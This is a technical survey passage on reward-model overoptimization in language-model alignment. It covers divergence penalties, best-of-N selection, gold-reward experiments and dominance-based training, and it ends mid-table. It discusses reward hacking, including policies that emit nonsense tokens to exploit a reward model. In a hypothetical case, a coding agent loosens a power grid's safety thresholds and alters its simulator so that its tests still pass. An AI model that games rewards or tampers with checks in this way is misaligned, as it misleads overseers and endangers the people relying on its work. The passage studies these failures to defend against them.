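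In the RLHF experiment, a larger reward model provided the gold reward. The reference policy scored 16.37. Training scored 9.16 without a penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty. The 0.13 gap between the two penalties is about half the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27 across five random seeds. These results use the best penalty strength for each method, which a developer who cannot measure V would have to guess.

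### Rényi budgets

The Rényi divergence of order α is a family of measures that runs from KL to the density-ratio cap. If w is the density ratio,

$$D_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln E_{\mathrm{ref}}[w^\alpha].$$

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1, equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and becomes the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α goes to infinity. Higher orders protect better against rare harm. If a true harm originally occurs at a rate of 1 in 10,000, capping the divergence at 1 nat limits that rate to at most 1.3% at order 2, 0.21% at order 4, 0.06% at order 10, and 0.027% (e times the original rate) at infinite order, whatever the proxy.

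Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove a different kind of limit. They assume that the tail of U falls at least as fast as $e^{-(t/K)^\theta}$, up to a constant factor, for some scale K. A θ of 2 corresponds to a Gaussian tail, and a θ below 1 allows a heavy one. Their theorem is

$$E_\pi[U] - E_{\mathrm{ref}}[U] \;\le\; C\left(2^{1/\theta}\,[D_\alpha + c]^{1/\theta} + 2\right),$$

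where C measures the spread of U and c depends only on α and θ. Both sides concern U, so the theorem limits proxy inflation and not true loss. In the four-response example, the proxy can never rise by more than 1.5, and true outcomes still get much worse. The bound is also loose, since it allows a gain of more than 2C even at zero divergence. It does not cover the Pareto example, whose tail is heavier than the assumption permits.

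Zhang and colleagues apply the same theorem to best-of-N. The Rényi divergence of best-of-N is at most ln N at every order, so the mean proxy reward grows at most in proportion to (ln N)^{1/θ}. They conclude that best-of-N avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. This holds for the proxy reward, but heavy-tailed errors can still cancel the gain in true outcomes.

They also derive the best policy under a Rényi budget, which gives zero probability to responses with U below some threshold t and reweights the rest by $(U-t)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$. As α grows, the weights above the threshold approach equality and the policy approaches a quantilizer. For any α, the policy's density ratio never falls as U rises, so the policy has a dominance certificate whether or not the budget protects against rare harm.

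In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a small proxy reward model and used a stronger one as the gold reward. The proxy's scores were roughly light-tailed, so they raised the scores' magnitudes to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which makes the tail heavy but preserves the ranking. With a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed while the proxy reward generally kept rising. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the gold reward typically rose and levelled off. Part of the difference may come from the strength of the penalty, because all runs used the same coefficient and the Rényi divergence never falls as its order rises.

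A second experiment used a heavy tail that came from the reward model itself. The policy learned to produce nonsensical token sequences that the reward model scored very highly. The gold reward, from a separate model that scored the decoded text, again rose and then declined under KL and levelled off under orders 2 and 4.

### Limiting how capable the optimizer is

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that some limit on optimization is unavoidable for agents that pursue a fixed objective defined over outcomes. In its model, the agent knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its proxy reward penalizes outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It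 then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes its tests.

Their first theorem gives the minimum information that a proxy must carry about the true reward for such an agent to be safe:

$$\text{bits} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(b)\big).$$

Bern(v) is a coin that lands heads with probability v, and V† is the lowest acceptable average true reward. The term b is the average true reward from expertly optimizing an arbitrary objective, plus half a standard deviation. The term p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. With V† = 0.5, b = 0.01 and p at one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits. A human comparison provides at most one bit, so a developer using only comparisons would need at least 2.3 million of them. Marklund and colleagues expect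 the real requirement to be far larger, because they think describing even one safe outcome could take terabytes.

The theorem assumes that learning the true reward of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows perfect generalization within known groups of outcomes but none between them. Reward models built on pretrained language models generalize much more broadly, so these figures do not directly apply to them.

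Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimization can be useful. For any number of bits, however small, some proxy carrying at most that much information, optimized to some strength, beats the best policy chosen without any information, provided those uninformed policies sometimes differ in true reward. Their proof uses a proxy U equal to a small multiple of the true reward V plus independent noise. As exponential tilting begins, the mean of V changes at a rate equal to the covariance between U and V, which remains positive because the noise is independent.

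The result does not hold for every proxy. In the four-response example the covariance is −0.25, so even very weak tilting lowers the mean true outcome. The theorem also does not determine how strong the optimization should be. Choosing the strength requires evidence about V, which is why experimenters use held-out judgements to choose N for best-of-N.

### Fresh labels

An evaluator can ignore U and have people judge a random sample of the learned policy's responses. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far the distribution in a sample of n independent judgements can be from the true one:

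$$\Pr\Big[\sup_t \big|\hat F_n(t) - F(t)\big| > \varepsilon\Big] \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting ε to 0.05 and the right-hand side to 5% gives n = ln(40)/0.005, which rounds up to 738. So 738 independent judgements are enough to estimate the policy's whole distribution of V to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, whatever the shape of the distribution and however bad the reward model. Doing this for the learned and reference policies at once, with 95% confidence in both estimates together, requires 877 judgements of each. Estimating a single policy's distribution to within 1 percentage point takes 18,445 judgements.

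The band is too wide to be useful for rarer harms. If a harm goes from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, both rates fit within 5 percentage points. For a harm of 1 in 10,000, 738 responses have a 93% chance of containing no cases, and from that result the evaluator could conclude only that the rate is below about 0.4%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 judgements with no cases.

The inequality also requires the policy to be fixed before the evaluator collects the judgements. If a developer adds the 738 judged responses to the training data, the judgements describe only the policy before that training. Judging the new policy on the same prompts does not fix this, because the new policy may have learned the approved answers to those prompts and be no better on others. Using the labels only to choose between policies also weakens the guarantee. If a developer picks the best of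 100 candidates, each with 738 judgements, the band has to widen to 7.5 points to cover them all.

A density-ratio cap lets a developer keep using the same labels when the reward model changes. If 30,000 judgements show that a harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the reference policy's responses, then it occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 best-of-10 responses. This holds even if the developer trains the reward model on those same judgements, because the cap applies to every reward model and the reference policy has not changed.

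### What the protection costs

The density-ratio cap limits good responses as well as harmful ones. If the reference policy solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, best-of-100 solves it at most once in 10,000. With a cap of k, the mean true outcome cannot exceed the reference policy's average over its best 1/k of responses. Any finite cap, chi-squared budget or Rényi budget of order above 1 also rules out responses that the reference policy never gives. Marklund and colleagues make the same point about limiting capability in general and suggest that agents could instead keep learning what people want while they act.

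Each of these limits is also relative to the reference policy. If the reference policy invents a citation in 20% of its answers, a cap of 5 allows the learned policy to invent one in every answer. If the reference policy never invents citations, no policy within the cap does either.

Fresh labels let the policy move any distance, but each new version needs new labels, which limits how quickly a developer can train and release it. The learned policy can also be bad and still prove no worse than the reference policy, if the reference policy is itself bad. Raters also make mistakes. If they miss an invented citation, 738 judgements will still estimate the distribution of their ratings to within 5 percentage points, but the true outcomes may be worse than the ratings.

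## Experiments that check the proxy against a gold reward

Researchers who measure overoptimization usually use a strong reward model as the gold reward, because collecting human ratings of every policy would cost too much. They score pairs of responses with this model and label the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then train a smaller proxy reward model on those labels, optimize a policy against it, and score the policy's responses with the gold model. Because the gold model can score millions of responses, they can measure the gold reward at every strength of optimization.

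Best-of-N experiments test the certificate directly. A best-of-N policy always dominates the reference policy on the proxy, so it always has a certificate, and the experiments only need to check the gold reward. Reinforcement learning tests the certificate less directly, because the trained policy may not dominate the reference policy on the proxy.

A policy whose mean gold reward has fallen from its peak is overoptimized, but it may still be an improvement if its mean stays above the reference policy's. The fall alone therefore doesn't show that the certificate failed to carry over. If the mean falls below the reference policy's, the policy can't dominate on the gold reward, because a dominating policy has at least as high a mean.

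### Where the gold reward peaks

The later studies described here build on the design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton used in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and held out 10% to test the proxies. The main policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human-written examples.

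They optimized this policy against each proxy, using best-of-N with N up to 60,000 and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. With both methods, the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. Setting the reference policy's mean to zero and writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves to the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

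The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The best-of-N curve reaches its peak of α²/(4β) at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, the KL divergence at that point is four times its value at the peak. For example, best-of-N has a KL divergence of ln N − (N − 1)/N, so a peak at 2 nats corresponds to about 19 draws. The fitted mean would then return to the reference policy's level at 8 nats, or about 8,100 draws. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

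Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, then used it to predict the results up to N = 60,000. In their fits, β fell as the proxy grew, which moves the peak in gold reward to a higher KL divergence. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and improved with more data after that. The peak came at almost the same KL divergence for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for the smaller one.

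Independent Gaussian noise in the proxy would not make the gold reward fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like stopping training early, because the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. A penalty that works this way can still prevent a large loss, but it does not steer the policy towards better responses at a given distance.

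They expect fresh labels to help more. If developers cover the distance d in k equal rounds, training a new proxy before each one, and α and β stay the same, the fitted curve for reinforcement learning gives a final gold reward βd ln k higher than a single round would. They derived this from the formula and did not test it with repeated rounds.

### How the peak grows with more comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They model the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses and carries no information about the others. If a share p of all responses suits a given prompt, then on average at most 2pM of the compared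 responses do. The best of n normal draws is on average no more than σ√(2 ln n) above the mean, which limits what the data can contribute. A KL budget of K nats sets a similar limit, because it allows roughly as much selection as choosing the best of e^K draws. Together, these limits give

$$\text{gain in mean gold reward} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

With p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the data limit only from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Increasing the KL budget K cannot raise the limit once K exceeds the logarithm in the formula. Aouad and colleagues advise setting K to about ln(pM).

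Their theory explains why gains level off, but it does not predict a fall. To show that a policy can come close to the limit, they use a proxy equal to each response's expected gold reward given the comparisons. With this proxy, every policy's mean proxy reward equals its mean gold reward, so optimizing the proxy can't lower mean gold reward. Trained reward models don't match this ideal proxy.

The experiments used a Llama-based model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. The training data contained 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 pairs of responses per prompt. For evaluation, the gold model and the proxy each scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The recorded result was the highest mean gold reward that best-of-N reached for any N tested.

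That peak followed a constant plus a multiple of √(ln M), with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 across the three proxy sizes when the labels had no noise. When noise changed a third of the labels, R² was about 0.95 to 0.96. Exponential tilting gave almost the same fits. A formula linear in M fitted much worse, with an R² of 0.57 for the smallest proxy. But ln M without the square root fitted that proxy about as well (0.990 against 0.992), and each fit has two free constants and only ten data points. The results therefore support slow growth more strongly than they support the square root.

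The experiments tested the data limit but not the limit set by K, because Aouad and colleagues let N vary and used the gold reward to pick the best value. Developers who have only the proxy may stop increasing N too early or too late and gain less.

### Choosing N from gold scores

Khalaf and colleagues offer a way to find the peak from a sample of responses that have both proxy and true scores. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, converts the proxy scores to ranks u between 0 and 1 and looks for the N at which the mean true reward stops rising. If V(u) is the true reward at rank u, that N satisfies

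$$\int_0^1 V(u)\,(1 + N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0.$$

The left side is the rate at which the mean true reward of best-of-N changes with N. In one of the paper's examples, V(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled to a maximum of 1, so the true reward rises up to the 92nd percentile of the proxy and then falls to zero at the top. The mean true reward is 0.19 for a single draw. The maximum given by the equation is at N = √156, or about 12.5, and the mean reaches 0.68 at 12 or 13 draws. At 156 draws it is back to 0.19.

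They also built a more realistic test from 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. The proxy agreed with the true reward except among the best 5% to 20% of summaries, where they reversed its order. They compared best-of-N with soft best-of-N, which draws N responses and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda U}$. A method succeeded if its summary beat a randomly chosen one by at least 10% in true reward. With a well-chosen λ, soft best-of-N did about 10% better on this measure from around 50 draws on, even when only the top 5% were reversed.

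To test trained proxies, the researchers used AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, as the gold reward. The proxies were much smaller, with 44 million parameters each, and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. Half of the runs had 25% label noise. The researchers repeated each setting with four random seeds and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts.

As N grew, the gold reward often rose and then fell, especially with noisy labels or fewer comparisons. In some runs it fell from the first extra draw, so the best choice was to ignore the proxy and return a single random response. In others it stayed flat or fell at first and rose only at large N. A developer who stopped at the first sign of decline would have missed this later rise. Khalaf and colleagues leave its cause to future work.

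They also provide evidence that selection experiments can substitute for ideal KL-penalized training. In their best-of-Poisson method, the number of draws is one plus a Poisson random variable. When the proxy rewards are uniform ranks, the method's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of that of exponential tilting at the same mean proxy reward.

HedgeTune needs gold-reward scores for the sample, so it helps most when the gold reward is too slow or expensive to use on every response. In the trained-proxy experiment, Khalaf and colleagues note that an ordinary search over settings would also find a good value.

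### Using correct answers as the gold reward

A correctness check can replace a gold reward model. It scores each answer 1 or 0, so if best-of-N answers correctly less often than the reference policy, the reference policy stochastically dominates it on the gold reward.

Gui and colleagues ran this test on PPE, a public dataset from 2024 with 32 responses to each prompt. It covers mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming. They tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks, giving 65 model-task pairs. For each pair, they compared the share of correct answers among the four responses the model scored highest with the share among all 32. The tail reading is the first share minus the second, so it is negative when the top-scoring responses are correct less often than the full set.

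Six of the 65 readings were negative, all on Python programming:

| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Tail reading | Best N, up to 32 | Fall in correctness from best N to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 0.537 | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.514 | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
| Starling-7B | 0.387 | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.464 | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.452 | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
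| Nemotron-340B | 0.477 | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |

For the four reward models with a best N of 1, best-of-32 had a proxy certificate but produced a lower share of correct programs than a single random draw. The loss was 16.5 percentage points with Starling-7B. The losses with InternLM2-1.8B and Skywork-Llama-8B could be due to chance, since they were not significant after correcting for testing many pairs. Nemotron, one of the four, has 340 billion parameters, so a large reward model is not necessarily safe.

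Most of these were poor proxies overall. A rank accuracy below 0.5 means that the reward model usually scores an incorrect program above a correct one, so a check of average accuracy on code would have caught them. Gui and colleagues tested how well different warning signs predicted that limiting N would help, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tail reading scored 0.983 and rank accuracy 0.972, a difference that could easily be chance. The spread of the highest proxy scores, which needs no labels, scored only 0.355, so a developer needs some correctness labels to detect the problem.

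The failures also depended on which model wrote the programs. Eurus-7B had a tail reading of +0.130 on programs by Llama-3-8B and −0.127 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. A developer who checked the reward model on the first set and then used it on the second would have been misled.

The incorrect programs with high scores looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more likely to parse without errors, define the requested function and explain it in a comment. They were less likely to include examples or tests. Gui and colleagues do not claim that these features caused the high scores.

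In their second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems, and four reward models scored them both with and without the question. The researchers repeated this on school mathematics questions, which gave 16 conditions in total. Only one condition, in which Tulu-3 8B scored answers without the question, showed a statistically clear fall in correctness within 256 draws. Correctness peaked there at 4 draws and was 6 points lower at 256. The top 1% of answers went from 5.4 points more accurate than average to 3.1 points less accurate.

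The missing question alone does not explain this fall. When Gui and colleagues kept the usual conversation format and replaced the question with a note saying they had omitted it, correctness peaked at 96 draws and did not clearly fall afterwards. It did not clearly fall with the wrong question in the usual format either. In the condition where correctness fell, they had also put the answer where the user's message normally goes, which may have contributed. A reward model that works in testing could therefore fail in deployment because the software formats its input differently.

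They then tested a cap on N. On half of the prompts they measured the tail reading, and if it was negative they chose the N that gave the most correct answers. On the other half they compared that N with best-of-32, and then they swapped the halves. The cap raised correctness by an average of 9.2 points across the six pairs with negative readings and 0.85 points across all 65 pairs. A version of soft best-of-N that they tuned on the same labels did about as well. For the four reward models with a best N of 1, capping N means not using the reward model.

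The cap is useful for tasks where developers have checked answers to a sample of problems but cannot check answers in deployment. It can only protect against what shows up in 32 draws. The reward models in PPE date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better or worse on code.

### How far a gold model can be trusted

A gold model is itself a proxy for what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study, because their experiments cannot detect a mismatch between the gold model's labels and human intentions. The proxy learns from those labels, so it inherits some of the gold model's mistakes. If the gold model overrates invented citations, for example, the proxy probably will too. A policy that invents citations will then score higher on both models, and the experimenter will count this as an improvement.

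One of their examples illustrates the problem. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best-of-10 answer was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. The best-of-100 answer, about a tornado, had a higher proxy reward but a gold reward of −0.34, a clear case of overoptimization. The best-of-30,000 answer, a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles, had a gold reward of 0.55, which is higher than the correct answer's.

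Shared mistakes like these would make overoptimization look milder than it is. Small proxies may make it look more severe, because proxies with 3 million or 44 million parameters are likely to be worse than those developers use in practice. Gao and colleagues also caution that similarities between the gold and proxy models may keep the results from transferring to human labels. Correctness checks avoid most of these problems, but they apply only to tasks with checkable answers and do not measure whether a response is safe or easy to understand.

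### From mean gold reward to gold quantiles

For gold rewards with many possible values, Gao, Khalaf and Aouad and their colleagues plot the mean as N grows. A higher mean can hide a failure of dominance, as it does in the example where V is proportional to u¹²(1 − u):

| Draws | Mean true reward | Share of responses with a true reward of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference policy) | 0.19 | 6.8% |
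| 12 | 0.68 | 33% |
| 50 | 0.43 | 8.5% |
| 80 | 0.32 | 2.0% |
| 156 | 0.19 | 0.05% |

At 80 draws the mean true reward is well above the reference policy's, but the highest true rewards are less than a third as common, so best-of-80 does not dominate the reference policy on V. In this example dominance fails from 50 draws onward, if not earlier, because the highest true rewards become rarer than under the reference policy. The mean falls below the reference policy's only after 156 draws, so an experimenter who checked only the mean would miss the failure for more than 100 values of N.

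Researchers could compute gold quantiles from data they already have. Suppose they have m responses to a prompt, with proxy and gold scores for each, and let $V_{(j)}$ be the gold reward of the response with the j-th lowest proxy reward. The share of best-of-N selections with a gold reward of v or lower is then

$$\hat F_N(v) = \sum_{j=N}^{m} \frac{\binom{j-1}{N-1}}{\binom{m}{N}}\,\mathbf{1}\big[V_{(j)} \le v\big].$$

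The fraction is the probability that the j-th response wins when N of the m responses compete. Gao et al., Aouad et al. and Gui et al. use the same weights to estimate the mean gold reward. Replacing the gold reward with an indicator of whether it is at most v, and averaging over prompts, gives the whole distribution. Aouad et al. plot the distribution of gold rewards for four prompts, but only for the reference policy's responses. All four distributions are skewed towards low scores, so looking only at the mean can miss a group of bad responses there as well.

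Estimates of the lowest quantiles would remain uncertain at large N. With 8,192 responses per prompt and N = 1,000, about 65% of selections come from the eight responses with the highest proxy rewards. Across 128 prompts, these total about 1,000 responses, so an estimate of the worst 1% of outcomes would depend mainly on about ten of them.

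## Training runs that use dominance as the constraint

Best-of-N and exponential tilting produce dominance on the proxy as a by-product, but a few researchers have built dominance into the training objective. Chittepu and colleagues come closest to training for a dominance certificate. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), is a variant of Safe RLHF that constrains the whole distribution of costs.

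### How RAD builds its constraint

Chittepu and colleagues fitted a reward model and a cost model to BeaverTails, a public dataset that compares responses separately for helpfulness and harmfulness. The policy maximizes the usual KL-penalized reward, under a constraint that compares the learned costs of its responses, pooled over prompts, with those of the reference policy's responses.

Let Q(q) be the cost at quantile q, where lower is better. Two totals describe how the policies differ:

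$$G^{+} = \int_0^1 \big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q)\big)_+\, dq, \qquad G^{-} = \int_0^1 \big(Q_\pi(q) - Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)\big)_+\, dq.$$

The plus sign after each bracket means that negative gaps count as zero. G⁺ therefore adds up the gaps at quantiles where the learned policy has a lower cost than the reference policy, and G⁻ adds up those where it has a higher cost. RAD requires G⁺ to be at least some margin κ.

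RAD calculates G⁺ using optimal transport, which matches one distribution to another with the smallest total penalty. Suppose the learned policy's two sampled costs are 1 and 6, and the reference policy's are 3 and 4. Each learned cost is paired with a reference cost, and the penalty is the amount by which the learned cost is lower, or zero if it is higher. Pairing them in order (1 with 3, 6 with 4) gives penalties of 2 and 0, an average of 1. The other pairing gives 3 and 0, an average of 1.5. Pairing in order always gives the lowest average, which is exactly G⁺. RAD then smooths the problem by letting each cost be matched partly with several others, which gives a gradient for training.

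Developers can also weight the quantiles. Equal weights give the mean cost, and a weight of 10 on the worst 10% of ranks and 0 elsewhere gives CVaR. The weights can also rise smoothly with the rank q towards the worst outcomes, as with 2q, 3q² or a multiple of $e^{3q}$. Averages of quantiles with non-decreasing weights are called spectral risk measures, and a single training method can target any of them.

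### Gaps in the other direction

A dominance certificate on costs requires G⁻ to be zero. RAD's constraint does not mention G⁻. The two totals are related by

$$E_{\mathrm{ref}}[\text{cost}] - E_\pi[\text{cost}] = G^{+} - G^{-}.$$

In the experiments, κ was 10. Suppose the reference policy always has a cost of 0, and the learned policy has a cost of −15 on 90% of responses and 30 on the other 10%. G⁺ is 13.5, so the learned policy satisfies the constraint, even though a tenth of its responses are far more harmful than anything the reference policy produces.

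Chittepu and colleagues prove that the weighted risk falls by at least κ − G⁻. The fall is guaranteed to reach κ only when "reverse violations vanish", meaning that G⁻ is zero for the chosen weights. They say that G⁻ typically approaches zero as training converges, but they don't list it separately in any results table. Readers therefore cannot tell whether any of the trained policies dominates the reference policy, even on the cost model.

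With equal weights, RAD's constraint is looser than Safe RLHF's. The reference policy's average cost was about 0, so Chittepu and colleagues set Safe RLHF's limit at −10 to make the comparison fair. By the identity above, that limit requires G⁺ − G⁻ to be at least 10, while RAD requires only that G⁺ be at least 10. Every policy that meets Safe RLHF's limit therefore meets RAD's constraint. If the learned policy in the example had a cost of −12 instead of −15 on its good responses, it would meet only RAD's constraint, with a G⁺ of 10.8 and an average cost of −7.8. A constraint that kept G⁻ near zero would match the certificate much more closely.

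### What the constraint rewards during training

RAD applies the constraint during training by adding a bonus to each sampled response's reward. Ignoring smoothing, the bonus is a multiplier λ times the share of quantile levels at which the learned policy's cost quantile is already below the reference policy's and the response's cost is no higher than the learned policy's quantile. RAD raises λ while G⁺ is below κ and lowers it once G⁺ is above κ.

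Suppose the learned policy has a lower cost than the reference policy at the lowest 95 of 100 levels and a higher cost at the top 5. A response at the learned policy's 30th percentile earns a bonus of 0.66λ, while a response at its 97th percentile and its most harmful response both earn nothing. Training discourages these last two relative to lower-cost responses, but the bonus does not favor the milder one, even though dominance fails in the worst 5%.

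Because of an approximation, the bonus depends only on a response's rank and not on the size of its cost. The exact gradient of a quantile includes the density of costs at that quantile, which is unknown, and Chittepu and colleagues leave it out. In one respect this makes RAD less sensitive to errors than Safe RLHF, which subtracts an amount proportional to the cost. If the cost model greatly overestimates the harm of one response, the error can change that response's bonus by at most λ under equal weights.

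### Results on the cost model

Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on instruction data to get the reference policy, then trained each version of RAD with three random seeds. They measured harm on BeaverTails test prompts with the cost model they had trained against. They also measured it on HarmBench, a benchmark of adversarial requests for harmful content, with GPT-4o-mini, which had played no part in training. For each HarmBench prompt, GPT-4o-mini compared one response from each of two models and picked the less harmful one or declared a tie.

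| Quantile weights | Safe, according to the cost model | HarmBench wins against Safe RLHF | HarmBench losses against Safe RLHF | HarmBench losses against the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% | 25.1% |
| Linear | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% | 12.4% |
| Power | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% | 14.1% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% | 12.7% |
| Wang (from insurance pricing) | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% | 19.3% |
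| CVaR, worst 10% | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% | 11.4% |
| Around the 90th percentile only | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% | 12.7% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | | | 11.5% |
| Reference policy | 55% | | | |

Evaluation with the cost model shows that training lowered the learned costs, but it can't show that the responses became safer, because any harm the cost model misses during training will also be missed in the evaluation.

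Even on the cost model, two of the seven RAD versions fell below Safe RLHF's 93% safe responses, although Chittepu and colleagues conclude that RAD models produce more safe responses than Safe RLHF. Those two versions also varied most between seeds, with standard deviations of 5 and 10 percentage points.

The paper also reports a "dominance difference", G⁺ minus G⁻, for two trained policies. With equal weights this is only the difference in mean cost, so a positive value does not show dominance. Under CVaR weights, RAD had a lower average cost than Safe RLHF over the worst 10% of responses but a higher average cost overall, so neither policy's costs can dominate the other's.

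The same objection applies to the helpfulness results, because they are scores from the learned reward model. It rated Safe RLHF's responses above those of the linear, CVaR and 90th-percentile versions, and about equal to those of the other versions.

### Results with an independent judge

GPT-4o-mini's judgments are better evidence about true outcomes because the policies could not exploit its errors during training. Every version of RAD beat the reference policy, winning between 67% and 77% of comparisons. Against Safe RLHF, equal weights gave no advantage, but five of the six other schemes won more often than they lost. Power weights had the clearest margin, winning 30.4% of comparisons and losing 20.7%, with standard deviations of 2.0 and 2.7 points. For equal weights and CVaR, the difference between wins and losses was well within the variation between seeds.

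The tail-weighted versions of RAD mostly did better than equal weights when another model judged them, which is evidence against the idea that tail weights always do damage by magnifying scoring errors. This comparison is also cleaner than the one with Safe RLHF, because all versions of RAD share a training algorithm. Safe RLHF trains an additional network, a critic that estimates future reward, and this may account for some of the difference between the two methods.

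HarmBench is a favourable setting for a tail constraint, however. Its prompts ask for harmful content, and a refusal is an easy safe answer that the fine-tuned model can probably already give. By the earlier argument about the lower tail, the constraint should help in that case and do damage where the easiest replacement is a harm that the cost model misses. The margin κ was also 10 for every weighting, which requires a different amount of change from each version, so some may have been trained harder towards refusal. GPT-4o-mini judged only harm, so a model that refused everything would do well.

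Win rates also do not measure severity. A policy that is slightly less harmful than its rival on 90% of prompts and catastrophically worse on the other 10% wins 90% of comparisons. To test whether the certificate carries over, Chittepu and colleagues would have needed to score each response on a scale and compare the quantiles of those scores with the reference policy's.

### Dominance over likelihoods

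An earlier method applied dominance to the probabilities a model assigns to responses. In *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (2024), Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues train directly on preferred and rejected responses, with no separate reward model. For each response they take the logarithm of the density ratio between the learned policy and the reference policy. They aim to make the distribution of these values for preferred responses dominate the distribution for rejected ones.

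Suppose two preferred responses have log ratios of 2 and −1, and two rejected responses have log ratios of 1 and −2. If we sort each group and compare them rank by rank, the preferred log ratio is higher by 1 at both ranks, so the preferred group dominates. The condition holds even though the preferred response at −1 has a lower log ratio than the rejected response at 1.

A second version of the method uses pairs of responses to the same prompt. It measures how many times more likely the preferred response is than the rejected one, and requires this ratio under the learned policy to dominate the same ratio under the reference policy.

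The training loss sorts both sets of values, subtracts them rank by rank, and averages $\ln(1+e^{-0.01\,\text{gap}})$. Unlike RAD's penalty, it has its largest gradient at ranks where the gap has the wrong sign. However, the loss is nearly linear for gaps of up to a few tens of nats, and a linear loss would compare only the means, regardless of sorting. The requirement at each rank therefore matters mainly for larger gaps.

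Melnyk and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on more than 60,000 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset. GPT-4 then judged the model's answers against reference answers on the 805 questions in AlpacaEval. The model won 31.3% of the time after training with the unpaired version of the method and 29.9% with the paired version. It won 27.4% after direct preference optimization, a standard method that compares responses pair by pair, and 17.1% before any of this training. On six other benchmarks, the methods performed about equally.

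The GPT-4 result is evidence of better answers on average, but a win rate does not measure performance at the low quantiles. GPT-4 was also not a fully independent judge, since it had produced the ratings in UltraFeedback. The dominance covers only the likelihoods of responses in the dataset, so a policy can rank all of those correctly and still write new responses that nobody has compared. Melnyk and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited by its training data and is not enough to make a deployed model safe.

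### Dominance under every reward that fits a ranking

A third use of dominance avoids estimating rewards. *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) starts from several users' rankings of sampled outputs. For each user, the learned policy must have an expected reward at least as high as the initial policy's under every reward function that agrees with that user's ranking. By Hadar and Russell's theorem, this condition is equivalent to ordinary dominance on the user's rank order.

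Suppose one user ranks three outputs A, B, C from best to worst, and another ranks them B, A, C. Moving probability from C to A or B benefits both users. Moving probability from A to B would harm the first user, so the method does not allow it. Training goes through the users repeatedly in random order, and for each user it moves probability to their favourite output from outputs that every user ranks below it.

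Farajzadeh and colleagues tested this on Point Bot, a simulated robot that travels from a start to a goal. Both simulated users preferred short routes, but only one wanted to avoid certain regions. The users' true rewards were known, so they measured V directly. To measure dominance, they drew 100 routes each from the old and new policies and counted how many could be paired one to one so that the user preferred the new route in every pair. A count of 100 means that the new sample dominates the old one.

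| Method | Reward gain, user 1 | Reward gain, user 2 | Routes paired, user 1 | Routes paired, user 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
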